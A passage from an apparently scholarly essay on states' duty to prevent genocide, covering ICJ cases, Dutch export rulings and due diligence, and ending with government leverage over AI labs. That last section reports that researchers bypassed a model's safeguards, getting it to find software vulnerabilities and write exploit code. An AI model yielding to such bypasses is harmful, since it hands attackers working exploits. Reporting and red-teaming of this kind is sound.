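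As in Bosnia, the alleged killers belonged to an armed force that no state admitted controlling, and the applicant claimed that a foreign government sustained it. Sudan asked the Court to order the UAE to ensure that armed units it supported, and anyone under its "control, direction or influence", did not commit genocide. Bosnia had obtained an order in those words in 1993. But the UAE does not border Sudan, and it has no history with the RSF like Serbia's with the Bosnian Serbs, many of whose officers had served in the same army as Serbia's. If the allegations were true, the UAE's influence would have come almost entirely from what it supplied. The case could therefore have shown how far supplying an armed force, without other ties to it, increases a state's duty to prevent genocide.

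The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. They can do so for a particular dispute, through a general declaration or in a treaty. Parties to the Genocide Convention normally consent through Article IX, but a state may make a reservation when it joins a treaty, stating that it does not accept a particular provision. The UAE made one to Article IX when it joined in 2005. Sudan argued that the wording of the UAE's reservation was unclear and that such a reservation defeated the Convention's purpose.

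On 5 May 2025 the Court rejected both arguments. It had already upheld Rwanda's reservation to Article IX in 2006, in a case brought by the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reasoning that such a reservation affects only the Court's jurisdiction. A state that makes one still has every duty in the Convention, including the duty to prevent genocide. The judges refused interim measures by fourteen votes to two and removed the case from the Court's list by nine votes to seven.

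The second vote was close because removing a case so early is unusual. Germany had asked the Court to remove Nicaragua's case a year before, and the Court refused because it did not "manifestly" lack jurisdiction. In 1999 the Court removed Yugoslavia's cases against Spain and the United States over the NATO bombing because both countries had reservations to Article IX. But it kept the Congo's 2002 case against Rwanda on its list and ruled on the reservation only after full argument. The seven judges in the minority wanted to keep Sudan's case on the list too, though it would probably have failed later unless the Court changed its position on these reservations.

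The Court did not address whether the UAE had armed the RSF, could have restrained it, or had tried to. In October 2025, five months after the case ended, the RSF captured the city of El Fasher and killed large numbers of civilians. Sudan had no way to hold the UAE accountable before the Court for its earlier actions or inaction.

More than a dozen states, including China, India and the United States, have reservations to Article IX. Yugoslavia made one when it filed a new accession to the Convention in 2001, so Bosnia might have been unable to sue if it had waited until then. The reservations also affect who faces a claim over Gaza. Germany supplied 31 per cent of Israel's imports of major arms in 2021–25, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Law for Palestine cites. Only the United States supplied more, and Nicaragua could not have sued it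 under the Convention without its specific consent, which its reservation requires for each case.

### Can the Court judge a supplier without the state it supplies?

Germany's fourth objection relies on the Monetary Gold principle, under which the Court will not decide a claim if it must first rule on the legal responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case. The principle is named after a dispute over gold that belonged to Albania's national bank and that German forces took from Rome in 1943. Italy, the bank's main shareholder, claimed the gold as compensation because Albania had nationalised the bank. In 1954 the Court declined to decide Italy's claim because it would first have had to determine whether Albania, which was not a party, had wronged Italy.

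Since then, the Court has refused to hear a claim on this ground only once, in *East Timor* (1995). Portugal had sued Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. The Court could not decide whether Australia had acted unlawfully without ruling on whether Indonesia's presence in East Timor was lawful.

The Court will not decline a case merely because its judgment would embarrass an absent state. In 1992 it allowed Nauru to sue Australia alone over damage from phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand. In *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters, it held Albania responsible without deciding whether Yugoslavia, which had allegedly laid them, was also responsible.

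Longobardo (2025), in *The Monetary Gold Principle and States' Obligations*, argues that claims about the duty to prevent genocide resemble *Corfu Channel*. Judges can treat the serious risk that triggers the duty as a fact, much as they treated the mines in that case, and ask what the respondent did about it without deciding whether the other state committed genocide. Longobardo contrasts this with a claim that one state assisted another's wrongful act. Such a claim fails unless the other state acted wrongfully, so the Monetary Gold principle may block it, as the International Law Commission has accepted.

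The difficulty is that, under paragraph 431 of the 2007 judgment, a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide or a related crime takes place. Longobardo accepts that this rule would make the Monetary Gold principle apply, but he rejects the rule, as described earlier.

Bosnia's claim did not raise this problem. The killers belonged to an entity that was not a state, and Serbia was the respondent, so the Court could find that the killers had committed genocide without judging any absent state. In Nicaragua's case the alleged killers are mainly Israeli soldiers. The Court might say that individuals committed genocide and leave Israel's responsibility open, but that distinction would be rather artificial, since a state is always responsible for the acts of its army.

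Germany argued the opposite in April 2024. In a pleading that its foreign ministry has put online, its counsel told the Court that it would have to make findings about Israel's conduct before it could make any finding against Germany. Just Security points out that Germany did not try to show that Israel had complied with the laws of war. In fact, Germany told the judges that restrictions on the entry and distribution of aid, rather than a lack of money, were keeping help from Palestinians.

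Nicaragua's wording gave some support to Germany's argument. Its first claim was that Germany had failed to prevent "the ongoing genocide", and Longobardo advises applicants to plead awareness of a serious risk instead of making this kind of claim. In September 2026 Argüello said that Nicaragua was not asking the Court to hold Israel responsible for anything. But he also said that Israel did not have to be present for the Court to determine that genocide was taking place, which comes close to asking for the finding that Germany says the Court cannot make.

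Scholars disagree about how wide the principle is. In *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* (University of Birmingham), Alexander Orakhelashvili argues that Nicaragua is not in Italy's position, because it wants nothing from Israel and does not claim that Israel has wronged it. He acknowledges that *East Timor* supports a wider version of the principle, which would suit Germany better. Wentker and Stendel, writing in Verfassungsblog (2024), argue that the Court cannot decide Nicaragua's claims to the extent that Israel's legal position is their very subject matter.

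On that approach, the Court could treat the claims differently. The claim that Germany assisted a genocide looks the most vulnerable, because it cannot succeed unless a genocide occurred. On the prevention claim, I find Longobardo's argument persuasive if a serious risk of genocide is enough for a breach, as one account of the November 2026 Myanmar judgment suggests. If a breach still requires a genocide to occur, Germany has the stronger argument on that claim too.

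Some tribunals have also held that the principle does not apply where another authoritative body has already settled the absent state's legal position. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on the International Court's advisory opinion about the Chagos Islands to decide a maritime boundary case without Britain. Al-Khasawneh suggested in his 2024 dissent that the Court's interim order against Israel, which South Africa had obtained that January, might serve the same purpose. This seems doubtful, because interim orders do not finally settle legal questions. A final judgment against Israel in South Africa's case would be a much stronger basis.

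The principle protects only absent states. It would not have stopped Sudan's claim, because the RSF is not a state and Sudan was the applicant.

### The Dutch courts

A national court does not need its own government's consent under Article IX, and the Monetary Gold principle has not stopped Dutch judges from assessing Israel's conduct. National courts are instead limited in how far they may direct foreign policy.

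The first of two important Dutch cases concerned the Netherlands' export of parts for Israel's F-35 fighter jets from a regional warehouse. Three organisations, including Oxfam Novib, asked the courts to stop the exports. On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the government to end them within seven days, because there was a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the laws of war. The court based its order on those laws and on export rules, not on the duty to prevent genocide.

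On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal judges should have left the assessment of risk to the minister, who had to reassess the export licence under the same clear-risk test. Otto Spijkers, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Dutch Court of Appeal Recognizes a Serious Risk of Genocide in Gaza* (2025), criticises the Supreme Court for avoiding the question of whether judges may step in in extreme cases. The minister was still bound by the test, so the government could not treat the exports purely as a matter of policy.

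The second case did concern the duty to prevent genocide. The Palestinian organisation Al-Haq and several other groups asked the Dutch courts to stop exports to Israel of military goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and dogs that the Israeli army could use. They also wanted the government to act against Dutch companies that did business with Israeli settlements.

The Dutch government had long argued that only an international court could determine whether its duties under Article I had begun. On 6 November 2025 the Court of Appeal in The Hague called this incorrect and irrelevant, because the duty to prevent genocide required only a serious risk of genocide, not proof that Israel was committing one. The judges reasoned that the duty would have little practical use if a state could wait for the International Court of Justice's final judgment. They found a serious risk in Gaza,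 relying on that court's interim orders against Israel and on reports by human rights organisations. They concluded that all parties to the Convention, including the Netherlands, therefore had to make efforts to prevent genocide.

The Dutch appeal judges acknowledged that the International Court had not expressly found a serious risk of genocide in its interim orders, but they thought its assessment amounted to such a finding. That inference is open to question, partly because interim orders rest on a limited examination of the evidence, although assessing a risk requires less proof than deciding whether genocide occurred. The judges did not rely on the orders alone, and they said the government had not sufficiently rebutted the evidence of a risk.

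Al-Haq nevertheless lost on every measure it had requested. The government was already refusing licences for military goods where there was a risk that Israel would use them in Gaza. Banning the export of dogs would have required new legislation, which a court could not order. The judges saw too little evidence that the existing policy of discouraging business involving the settlements was ineffective. They followed earlier Dutch rulings that individuals cannot rely directly on Article I, but said a civil court may still consider whether the state has breached its general duty of care by not taking a particular measure. The government has wide discretion in choosing measures, and the judges thought they should be especially restrained in summary proceedings, a quick procedure that ends in a provisional ruling.

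The point about dogs is hard to reconcile with international law, which does not let a state excuse a breach by pointing to gaps in its own statutes. But the judges were describing the limits of their own powers, and parliament could still pass a ban.

This ruling supports the distinction that Longobardo's argument depends on. The judges assessed the risk of genocide by a state that was not a party to the case, and the efforts required of the Netherlands, without deciding whether genocide had occurred. They did not hold that the Netherlands had breached its duty, so they did not have to decide whether a state can breach the duty if no genocide occurs.

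American judges have been less willing to consider such claims. In *Defense for Children International–Palestine v. Biden*, Palestinian organisations and individuals accused President Joe Biden and two of his ministers of failing to prevent a genocide in Gaza and of being complicit in it, through US military and political support for Israel. On 31 January 2024 a federal court in California dismissed the case because it concerned foreign policy, which the US Constitution leaves to the political branches. The judge thought it plausible that Israel's conduct amounted to genocide and urged the government to examine its support, though this request was not legally binding.

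### Does supplying arms or money raise the duty?

None of these decisions is a final ruling on whether a supplier breached its duty to prevent genocide, and some did not concern that duty.

| Case | Support at issue | Kind of ruling so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. Germany | Arms licences and political support for Israel; suspended payments to UNRWA | Interim (April 2024); ruling on jurisdiction and admissibility pending | No interim measures; the case continues |
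| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates | Alleged weapons, money and political support for the RSF | Jurisdictional (May 2025) | Case removed from the list |
| Dutch F-35 case | Aircraft parts for Israel | Summary proceedings, with a Supreme Court ruling in October 2025 | Minister must reassess the licence |
| Al-Haq v. Netherlands | Military goods, dogs and trade with settlements | Summary proceedings (November 2025) | Duty to prevent genocide has begun; no measures ordered |
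| Defense for Children International–Palestine v. Biden | US military and political support for Israel | Dismissed as a matter of foreign policy (January 2024) | No decision on the duty |

In Al-Haq's case, the Court of Appeal based the Netherlands' duty on its status as a party to the Convention. On that reasoning, the Netherlands would have had to try to prevent genocide even if it had never sold anything to Israel.

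Supply mattered at the next step, when the judges considered what the government should do. Only a state that exports military goods can refuse licences for them. The Dutch government defeated the claim about military goods largely because it was already refusing licences where there was a risk of use in Gaza. A steep fall in new licences helped Germany avoid an interim order in 2024. These outcomes are some evidence that judges expect a supplier to use its power to refuse licences. The evidence is indirect, since neither court compared a supplier's duty with that of other states, and the International Court did not say whether Germany would have been in breach if its exports had stayed high.

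It is also unsettled whether continuing to supply arms itself breaches the duty to prevent genocide. In 2007 the Court treated active help as a matter of complicity and a failure to prevent genocide as an omission. Longobardo argues that the duty to prevent also forbids support that falls short of complicity, when the supplier knows of a serious risk of genocide. On his view, a government that keeps approving shipments after clear warnings could breach the duty by doing so, even if it protests in private.

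A court could probably reach the same result without his reading, by treating the failure to suspend exports as the omission. But the supplier might then argue, as Germany does, that it had used other reasonable means. If Nicaragua's prevention claim survives Germany's objections, the Court will have to decide whether diplomatic pressure and aid are enough when a state is still licensing arms exports.

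## Whether the test applies beyond genocide

In its 2007 judgment on Serbia, the International Court of Justice did not "purport to establish a general jurisprudence" for the many treaties that oblige states to prevent something. In paragraph 429, just before it introduced capacity to influence, it named four such treaties as examples: the conventions on torture, attacks on diplomats and other protected persons, attacks on UN personnel, and terrorist bombings. The Court reasoned that the content of each duty depends on the wording of the treaty and the nature of the acts it aims to stop.

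The Court declined to decide whether states have a general obligation, apart from any treaty, to prevent others from violating certain norms of general international law.

### What paragraph 429 leaves open

Because of this paragraph, nobody can cite the judgment as authority that a state must restrain any dangerous group it has influence over. But the Court did not rule out such a duty, and it left room for another treaty or a rule of customary law to contain a duty like the one in Article I of the Genocide Convention.

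The Court had good reason to be cautious, because the prevention clauses in all four of its examples focus on a state's own territory, while Article I of the Genocide Convention has no such limit. The torture convention requires measures to prevent torture "in any territory under its jurisdiction". The other three mainly require each state to take steps to stop people on its territory from preparing attacks at home or abroad, and to exchange information with other states.

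Some of the Court's reasoning would also make sense outside genocide. The Court rejected futility as a defence partly because several states together might achieve what none could achieve alone, which is equally true of famine, pollution or terrorism. It also took its rule on when a breach occurs from the general law of state responsibility. Others can argue that the same reasoning suits another duty, but they must base the argument on that duty's text and purpose.

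### The laws of war

The best candidate for applying the test beyond genocide is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. In it, the parties "undertake to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. On a narrow reading, each state must ensure respect by its own armed forces, its officials and the people under its authority. On a wide reading, it must also try to make other states and armed groups comply, even in wars in which it takes no part.

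The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes these treaties, has favoured the wide reading for decades. In its commentaries from the 1950s, it wrote that when one party fails to comply with the Conventions, the others "may, and should" try to bring it back into compliance. Its 2005 study of customary law, published two years before the judgment against Serbia, contains a rule that states "must exert their influence, to the degree possible", to stop violations.

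The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention comes very close to the Court's test. It describes a duty of due diligence, and what that duty requires depends on how grave the violation is, what means are reasonably available to the state, and how much influence the state has over those responsible. The duty includes preventing violations when there is a foreseeable risk of them. According to the commentary, a state that finances, equips, arms or trains a warring party's forces is in a unique position to influence them.

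On this reading, the duty would cover far more than Article I of the Genocide Convention does. It would apply to the shelling of a hospital or the abuse of prisoners, without proof that anyone intended to destroy a group. A government that arms an ally would have to use its influence much more often and much earlier than the Convention requires.

The International Court has partly endorsed the wide reading of common Article 1. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it relied on the article to hold that the United States must not encourage the contras to violate the laws of war, which is only a duty to refrain. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it stated that every state party to the Geneva Conventions must ensure compliance with them, even if it is not involved in the conflict. Judge Pieter Kooijmans objected that the Court gave no grounds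 for this and that the drafting history did not support it. The Court repeated the statement in April 2024, when it refused Nicaragua's request for interim measures against Germany. But it has never explained what an outside state must do, or adopted the ICRC's view that this depends on the state's influence.

The United States has been the most explicit of the states that reject the wide reading. In April 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that his government did not share this "expansive interpretation", although it encouraged its partners to obey the laws of war as a matter of policy. The Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven had given this position some historical support in 1999, when he concluded from the records of the 1949 conference that the delegates were mainly thinking of respect by each country's own population. In its 2020 commentary on the Third Convention,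 the ICRC acknowledged disagreement about whether the positive duty to influence others is a legal one.

Longobardo nevertheless treats this duty and the duty to prevent genocide as the only "clearly binding" rules that require states to act against atrocities by others. That seems too confident about common Article 1, when the world's largest arms exporter denies that it has such a duty. The opponents also have the stronger argument from the drafting history. But the Court held in 2007 that "undertake" in the Genocide Convention expresses a formal promise, and common Article 1 uses the same verb. Together with the Court's statements in 2004 and 2024, this makes it hard to argue that outside states have no duty. Measuring that duty by a state's influence has weaker support, since the idea rests mostly on the ICRC's own work.

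Enforcement would also be difficult. The Geneva Conventions have no equivalent of Article IX of the Genocide Convention. Nicaragua could raise common Article 1 against Germany only by relying on Germany's general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and many states have not made a declaration accepting it.

### Crimes against humanity

Crimes against humanity are acts such as extermination, enslavement, torture and persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. They don't require proof of intent to destroy a group, so a duty to prevent them would cover many atrocities that fall short of genocide, probably including much of what happened in Bosnia before Srebrenica. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Critical juncture for proposed crimes against humanity treaty* (2026), no treaty yet deals specifically with preventing and punishing these crimes.

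The International Law Commission completed a draft treaty on crimes against humanity in 2019. Under Article 3, each state "undertakes to prevent and to punish" these crimes, wording that closely follows Article I of the Genocide Convention. Under Article 4, each state undertakes to prevent them through laws and other measures "in any territory under its jurisdiction", the wording used in the torture convention, and through cooperation with other states and international organisations.

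Whether the draft creates a duty based on influence depends on how these two articles relate. Van den Herik and Irving (2018), in *Due Diligence and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide and Crimes Against Humanity*, argue that the general undertaking, which was Article 2 in the earlier draft they used, is an independent obligation with the same content as Article I. In their view, it is a duty to rescue that applies abroad when atrocities are imminent or under way. Article 4, by contrast, obliges states to keep the conditions for such crimes from arising at home.

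Some argue that the draft's general undertaking to prevent crimes against humanity imposes the same duty as the Genocide Convention's undertaking to prevent genocide. The two undertakings use almost the same words, the definitions of the two crimes overlap, and political statements about preventing atrocities usually mention both. Sean Murphy, who led the Commission's work on the draft, also expressly connected the general undertaking with the Genocide Convention in his first report and distinguished it from the territorial provision. If they are right, everything the Court wrote in 2007 about capacity to influence also applies to crimes against humanity.

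The Commission's commentary counts against this argument. It states that the later articles, beginning with Article 4, will address the content of the general undertaking, as van den Herik and Irving acknowledge. Longobardo concludes that the duty as drafted has no significant external dimension.

The history of the Genocide Convention supports Longobardo's reading. The Court held that Article I imposes a separate duty partly because the drafters had left out a Dutch phrase tying it to "the following articles". The Commission's commentary on crimes against humanity links the general undertaking to the articles that follow, much as the Dutch phrase would have done. A state with influence abroad would still have to cooperate with other governments under Article 4, because the cooperation requirement has no territorial limit, but this is a weaker duty than using every reasonable means to restrain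 the perpetrators.

Until there is a treaty on crimes against humanity, any duty to prevent them in other countries has to come mainly from customary law, as van den Herik and Irving accept. Customary law requires consistent practice by states that believe the law obliges them to act. Nollkaemper found hardly any such practice on genocide abroad, even though a treaty already imposes the duty to prevent it. There is probably not much more practice on crimes against humanity.

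Negotiations for a treaty on crimes against humanity are now under way. The UN General Assembly was deadlocked over the draft for five years before deciding in December 2024 to open formal talks, according to Wetzel's *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (2026). Just Security's *Negotiating a Treaty on Crimes Against Humanity* reports that a first round was scheduled in New York from 19 to 30 January 2026. States had until 30 April to propose amendments, and Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations for the international convention on prevention and punishment* (2025) suggested thirteen changes to the text. Lord, McInnes and colleagues (2026), in *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?*, counted 64 proposed amendments by June.

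Wetzel reports that more than 80 states, some on behalf of groups of countries, spoke when the Assembly's legal committee debated the negotiations on 12 and 13 October 2026. The negotiations are due to end in 2029. The preparatory committee has agreed to admit campaign groups, universities and companies that have no formal status at the UN. The International Commission of Jurists' *ICJ and Partners Call for Inclusive Civil Society Participation in Negotiations* (2026) welcomed that decision. Human Rights Watch warned in January of "entrenched opposition", so the treaty may end up weaker than the draft, or fail.

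Governments that want a duty like Serbia's could propose that Article 4 also cover persons abroad whom a state can effectively influence. If they leave the wording alone, judges will probably have to settle the disagreement years from now. Van den Herik and Irving also suggest a forum where states with influence over a developing crisis would explain what they are doing about it. They prefer this to a monitoring committee, which many governments would consider too intrusive in foreign policy. The explanations would gradually build a record of what capacity to influence means in practice, which the Genocide Convention has never had.

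### Duties that begin with territory

Most duties to prevent harm in other countries depend instead on where the dangerous activity takes place. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces the idea of due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners. In the twentieth century, courts derived it from the principle that a state must not let people use its territory to harm other states. In *Corfu Channel*, the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court referred to every state's obligation not to knowingly allow such use.

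The main modern example is the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, which the International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities. Article 3, as quoted in UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, requires the state of origin to "take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm" or at least to minimise the risk. The state of origin is the one with the activity on its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. Like the duty to prevent genocide, the duty to prevent transboundary harm is an obligation of conduct. The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, such as a chemical spill or a burst dam.

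Suppose a chemical plant stands on a river just upstream of a border. The host country can inspect the plant, fine its owner and close it down. A third country's state bank lent the money to build the plant and could call in the loan if the owner ignored safety rules, so that country may well have more practical influence over the owner than the local inspectors do. The 2001 articles put the duty on the host country, and the lending country has none unless it has jurisdiction or control over the activity, although its influence would count under the 2007 test.

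Jurisdiction also makes it easier to tell which state has the duty. A government knows which factories are in its territory, but how much influence it has over a foreign company or militia is a matter of judgment. The drawback is that a very influential state may have no duty, while a weak government has to control a company much richer than itself.

In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore the deep seabed for minerals. It held that rich and poor sponsors have the same general responsibilities, because otherwise companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict regulation. But it accepted that the duty to take precautions varies with a state's capabilities. It also held that due diligence may become more demanding as scientific and technical knowledge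 advances. Van den Herik and Irving apply this to warnings of atrocities from satellites and mobile phones.

### Capability in the 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice addressed due diligence again in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry a lot of weight as statements of the law. The Court confirmed that customary law obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. A state meets this duty by acting with due diligence, and the Court called the standard stringent because the threat is so serious.

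Due diligence in the opinion requires states to adopt and enforce rules that bring about deep and rapid cuts in emissions. They must also keep up with the science, assess the risks of new activities and consult other states. The 2007 judgment gave far less detail about what Serbia should have done.

Under the climate opinion, the standard also varies with each state's capabilities, mainly whether it has the money, technology and administration to control emissions under its own jurisdiction. A rich country with strong institutions must do more than a poor one, although limited means do not justify undue delay or exempt a state altogether. The 2007 test also made the required effort depend on what a state could do, but the relevant ability in the Serbian case was being able to affect what an army in another country would do.

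The duty to prevent climate harm requires a state to deal with sources of emissions under its jurisdiction or control, and the state's capability affects how much it must do. The Court did not make this duty depend on influence over other governments, such as the heavy pressure a large coal importer may be able to put on an exporting state. It dealt with relations between states mainly through a separate duty to cooperate, which includes helping poorer countries with finance and technology.

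The passages on companies are probably the most important for governments with large private industries. The Court held that a state must regulate private actors as part of its due diligence, and that it may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. As in the judgment against Serbia, the state is responsible for its own failure to act, so nobody has to show that the companies' acts are attributable to it.

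The Court also said that a government might fail to protect the climate by, among other things, granting exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels. So a state's financial support for an industry can count against it, as can its failure to regulate. But the Court did not say that a state must do more about a company's emissions because it subsidises the company, and it did not consider a government that funds a producer in another country.

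### Companies that a state owns or supports

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights deal with that kind of financial relationship more directly. The Harvard professor John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They are not binding, and their introduction states that they create no new obligations in international law.

Under Principle 4, states should take "additional steps" to protect people against abuses by companies that they own or control, or that receive substantial support from state bodies such as export credit agencies. Where appropriate, the state should require these companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm they might cause and dealing with it. According to the commentary, the closer a company is to the state, or the more it relies on taxpayers' support, the stronger the "policy rationale"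 for making sure that it respects human rights. Ruggie evidently chose this phrase with care, because a stronger policy reason does not create a stricter legal duty unless the state is already responsible for the company's acts.

Principle 4 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights is still the clearest international statement that a state should do more to prevent abuses by companies it funds. Some of the reasoning is the same as in the 2007 judgment. A government that owns a company can appoint directors, and one that guarantees its loans can attach conditions, so both have means of influence that other governments lack.

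Principle 19 concerns companies, not states. When a company finds human rights abuses connected with its business, its response should depend partly on its leverage, which the commentary defines as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A clothing brand that buys most of a factory's output has a lot of leverage over conditions there. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for instance by joining with other buyers, and should consider ending the relationship if that fails.

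Leverage closely resembles capacity to influence, but Ruggie did not think it should create responsibility. In a 2008 report he rejected the popular idea that companies are responsible for abuses within their "sphere of influence". He objected that this would hold them responsible for harm they had no part in, simply because they might have been able to do something about it. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's leverage affects what it should do only if the company has caused the harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it through its operations, products or services. Article I of the Genocide Convention, at least on the broader reading, requires no such connection between the state and the killers.

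Human rights experts have sometimes gone further with states. In 2000 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors a major human rights treaty, held that states must prevent third parties from violating the right to health in other countries if they can influence those third parties by legal or political means. The committee's interpretations are authoritative but do not bind the treaty's member states.

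A group of experts drew a finer distinction in the Maastricht Principles of 2011, which are not binding either. Under these principles, a state *must* regulate a company that has its main place of business there. A state that cannot regulate a company but can influence it, for example through public purchasing or diplomacy, *should* use that influence. The experts evidently thought the case for a legal duty was stronger where a state can regulate a company than where it can only influence it.

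The table compares these rules with the duty to prevent genocide.

| Rule | Who must act | What capacity consists of | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention, Article I | Every party | Influence over the likely perpetrators, anywhere | Binding |
| Common Article 1, on the wide reading | Every party, including outsiders to the war | Influence over the warring parties | Binding treaty, but states dispute this reading |
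| Draft articles on crimes against humanity | Each state, in territory under its jurisdiction and through cooperation | Mainly the power to legislate and act at home | Under negotiation |
| Prevention of transboundary environmental harm | The state with territory, jurisdiction or control | Ability to regulate the activity | Binding under customary law |
| Guiding Principle 4 | States that own, control or substantially support a company | Ownership rights and conditions on support | Not binding |
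| Guiding Principle 19 | Companies | Leverage over those who cause the harm | Not binding |

### Is there a general duty?

Some lawyers think these separate rules express a single broader one. On this view, a state that knows, or should know, of a serious danger to the rights of others must use any reasonable means it has to reduce that danger. Those means would include its influence over people abroad.

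The argument for applying the test beyond genocide begins with a similarity among existing duties. Courts have asked similar questions about mines, pollution and massacres: what the state knew, what it could do, and whether it made a reasonable effort. If the same questions recur in unrelated fields, they may come from a common principle. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) observes that reasonableness, state control, good government and foreseeability have been associated with due diligence since the late nineteenth century.

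One could then argue that territory matters only because it usually gives a state the power to act. A government can normally stop a crime in its own capital but can do little about one on another continent. Some states do have influence abroad, however, as Belgrade had over the Bosnian Serb army, and it is hard to see why a border should excuse the state best able to help. In 2010, the American scholar Monica Hakimi proposed a similar framework, in which a state's duty to protect people from others depends on its relationship with the abuser and on the kind of harm.

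Opponents reply that due diligence is a standard of conduct attached to particular rules and cannot create a duty by itself. A doctor must treat patients with reasonable care, but that standard does not determine who her patients are. In the same way, due diligence sets how hard a state must try to prevent genocide or pollution once another rule obliges it to try.

The common features also do not prove that a single rule exists. Treaty drafters often copy each other, and any duty to make an effort will raise questions about knowledge and means. The territorial limits in the torture convention and the 2001 articles also look deliberate. If a general duty to use influence already existed, those limits would have little effect, because a state could stay within them and still breach the general duty.

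A duty to prevent every serious harm would also be much broader than the duty to prevent genocide, because genocide is rare and narrowly defined. It would involve powerful states in the internal affairs of most countries where they trade, and many governments would see that pressure as interference.

The climate opinion fits the narrower view better, because the Court tied due diligence to an existing customary duty to prevent environmental harm. But not everyone reads it that way. LCIL, the international law centre at Cambridge, advertised a lecture by Penelope Ridings on whether the Court had "opened the door" to a general obligation not to harm other states' rights and interests, or had kept due diligence as a standard attached to other rules. Even a general obligation of that kind would not be enough to support a duty based on influence, because a duty not to cause harm is much narrower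 than a duty to stop harm that others cause.

Ridings is well placed to influence the answer because the International Law Commission took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed her to lead the work (*Due diligence in international law*). An earlier attempt by the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had mixed results. In *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, French and Stephens (2014) set out to discover whether the term had the same meaning in different fields of law. Oyarzábal reports that the group stopped because it lacked a workable method for comparing the fields. This is some evidence that the standard depends more on context than supporters of a general duty suppose.

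Ridings presented her first report to the Commission in 2026. It surveys the history and identifies questions for later, but does not decide whether due diligence is a separate obligation. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, agreed in July that it was too early for a firm position. He noted that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a version of due diligence that would bind states independently, have a lower threshold of harm and extend beyond the environment. Most states had associated due diligence with primary obligations, which are the rules on what states must do rather than on the consequences of a breach. That does not settle whether due diligence is a separate obligation, since a general duty of due diligence would also be a primary obligation.

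He also thought the report had barely addressed the basic question of whether due diligence is essentially about territory and neighbours or about how states should behave wherever they act. He pointed out that a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, connected due diligence with sovereignty but did not mention territory. He wanted the Commission to take each state's abilities into account and to examine how due diligence relates to complicity, arms transfers, common Article 1 and the duty to prevent genocide. If the Commission does so, it will have to consider whether influence abroad counts outside the Genocide Convention.

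The General Assembly's legal committee was due to take up the first report from 26 October 2026, according to Ridings, and states have been asked for examples of their practice for the second. Those examples could matter a great deal, because a general duty in customary law would need evidence that states accept one. So far there is little such evidence, and the opponents have the stronger case. Their objection still leaves a role for influence outside genocide, but anyone who wants to rely on a state's influence must first identify a binding rule that requires the state to prevent the harm, and then show that the rule extends to people the state can influence but not control.

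## What influence states have over frontier AI laboratories

A frontier laboratory is a company that develops the most capable AI models. Most are established or do their main work in the United States or China, which are their host states. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, are American, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance are Chinese. Other governments are funder states, which supply laboratories with capital, contracts or subsidised resources. Some also control chips, electricity or access to a large market.

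In 2007 the International Court of Justice assessed Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serb army by considering almost any link that could affect what the army did. Governments' links to AI laboratories are just as varied, and some give a government very little say. It is useful to know whether each link lets a government change what a laboratory does, how quickly it can do so, and whether any government has used it.

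### The order against Fable 5

The best-documented case of a government putting pressure on a laboratory began on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's export control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. The directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and one other model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. AP published *Anthropic says it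 has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) a little over five hours after the directive arrived.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

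The administration blamed Anthropic. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports a senior official's view that the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust in it. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the flaw as minor, but the sequence of events is not in dispute.

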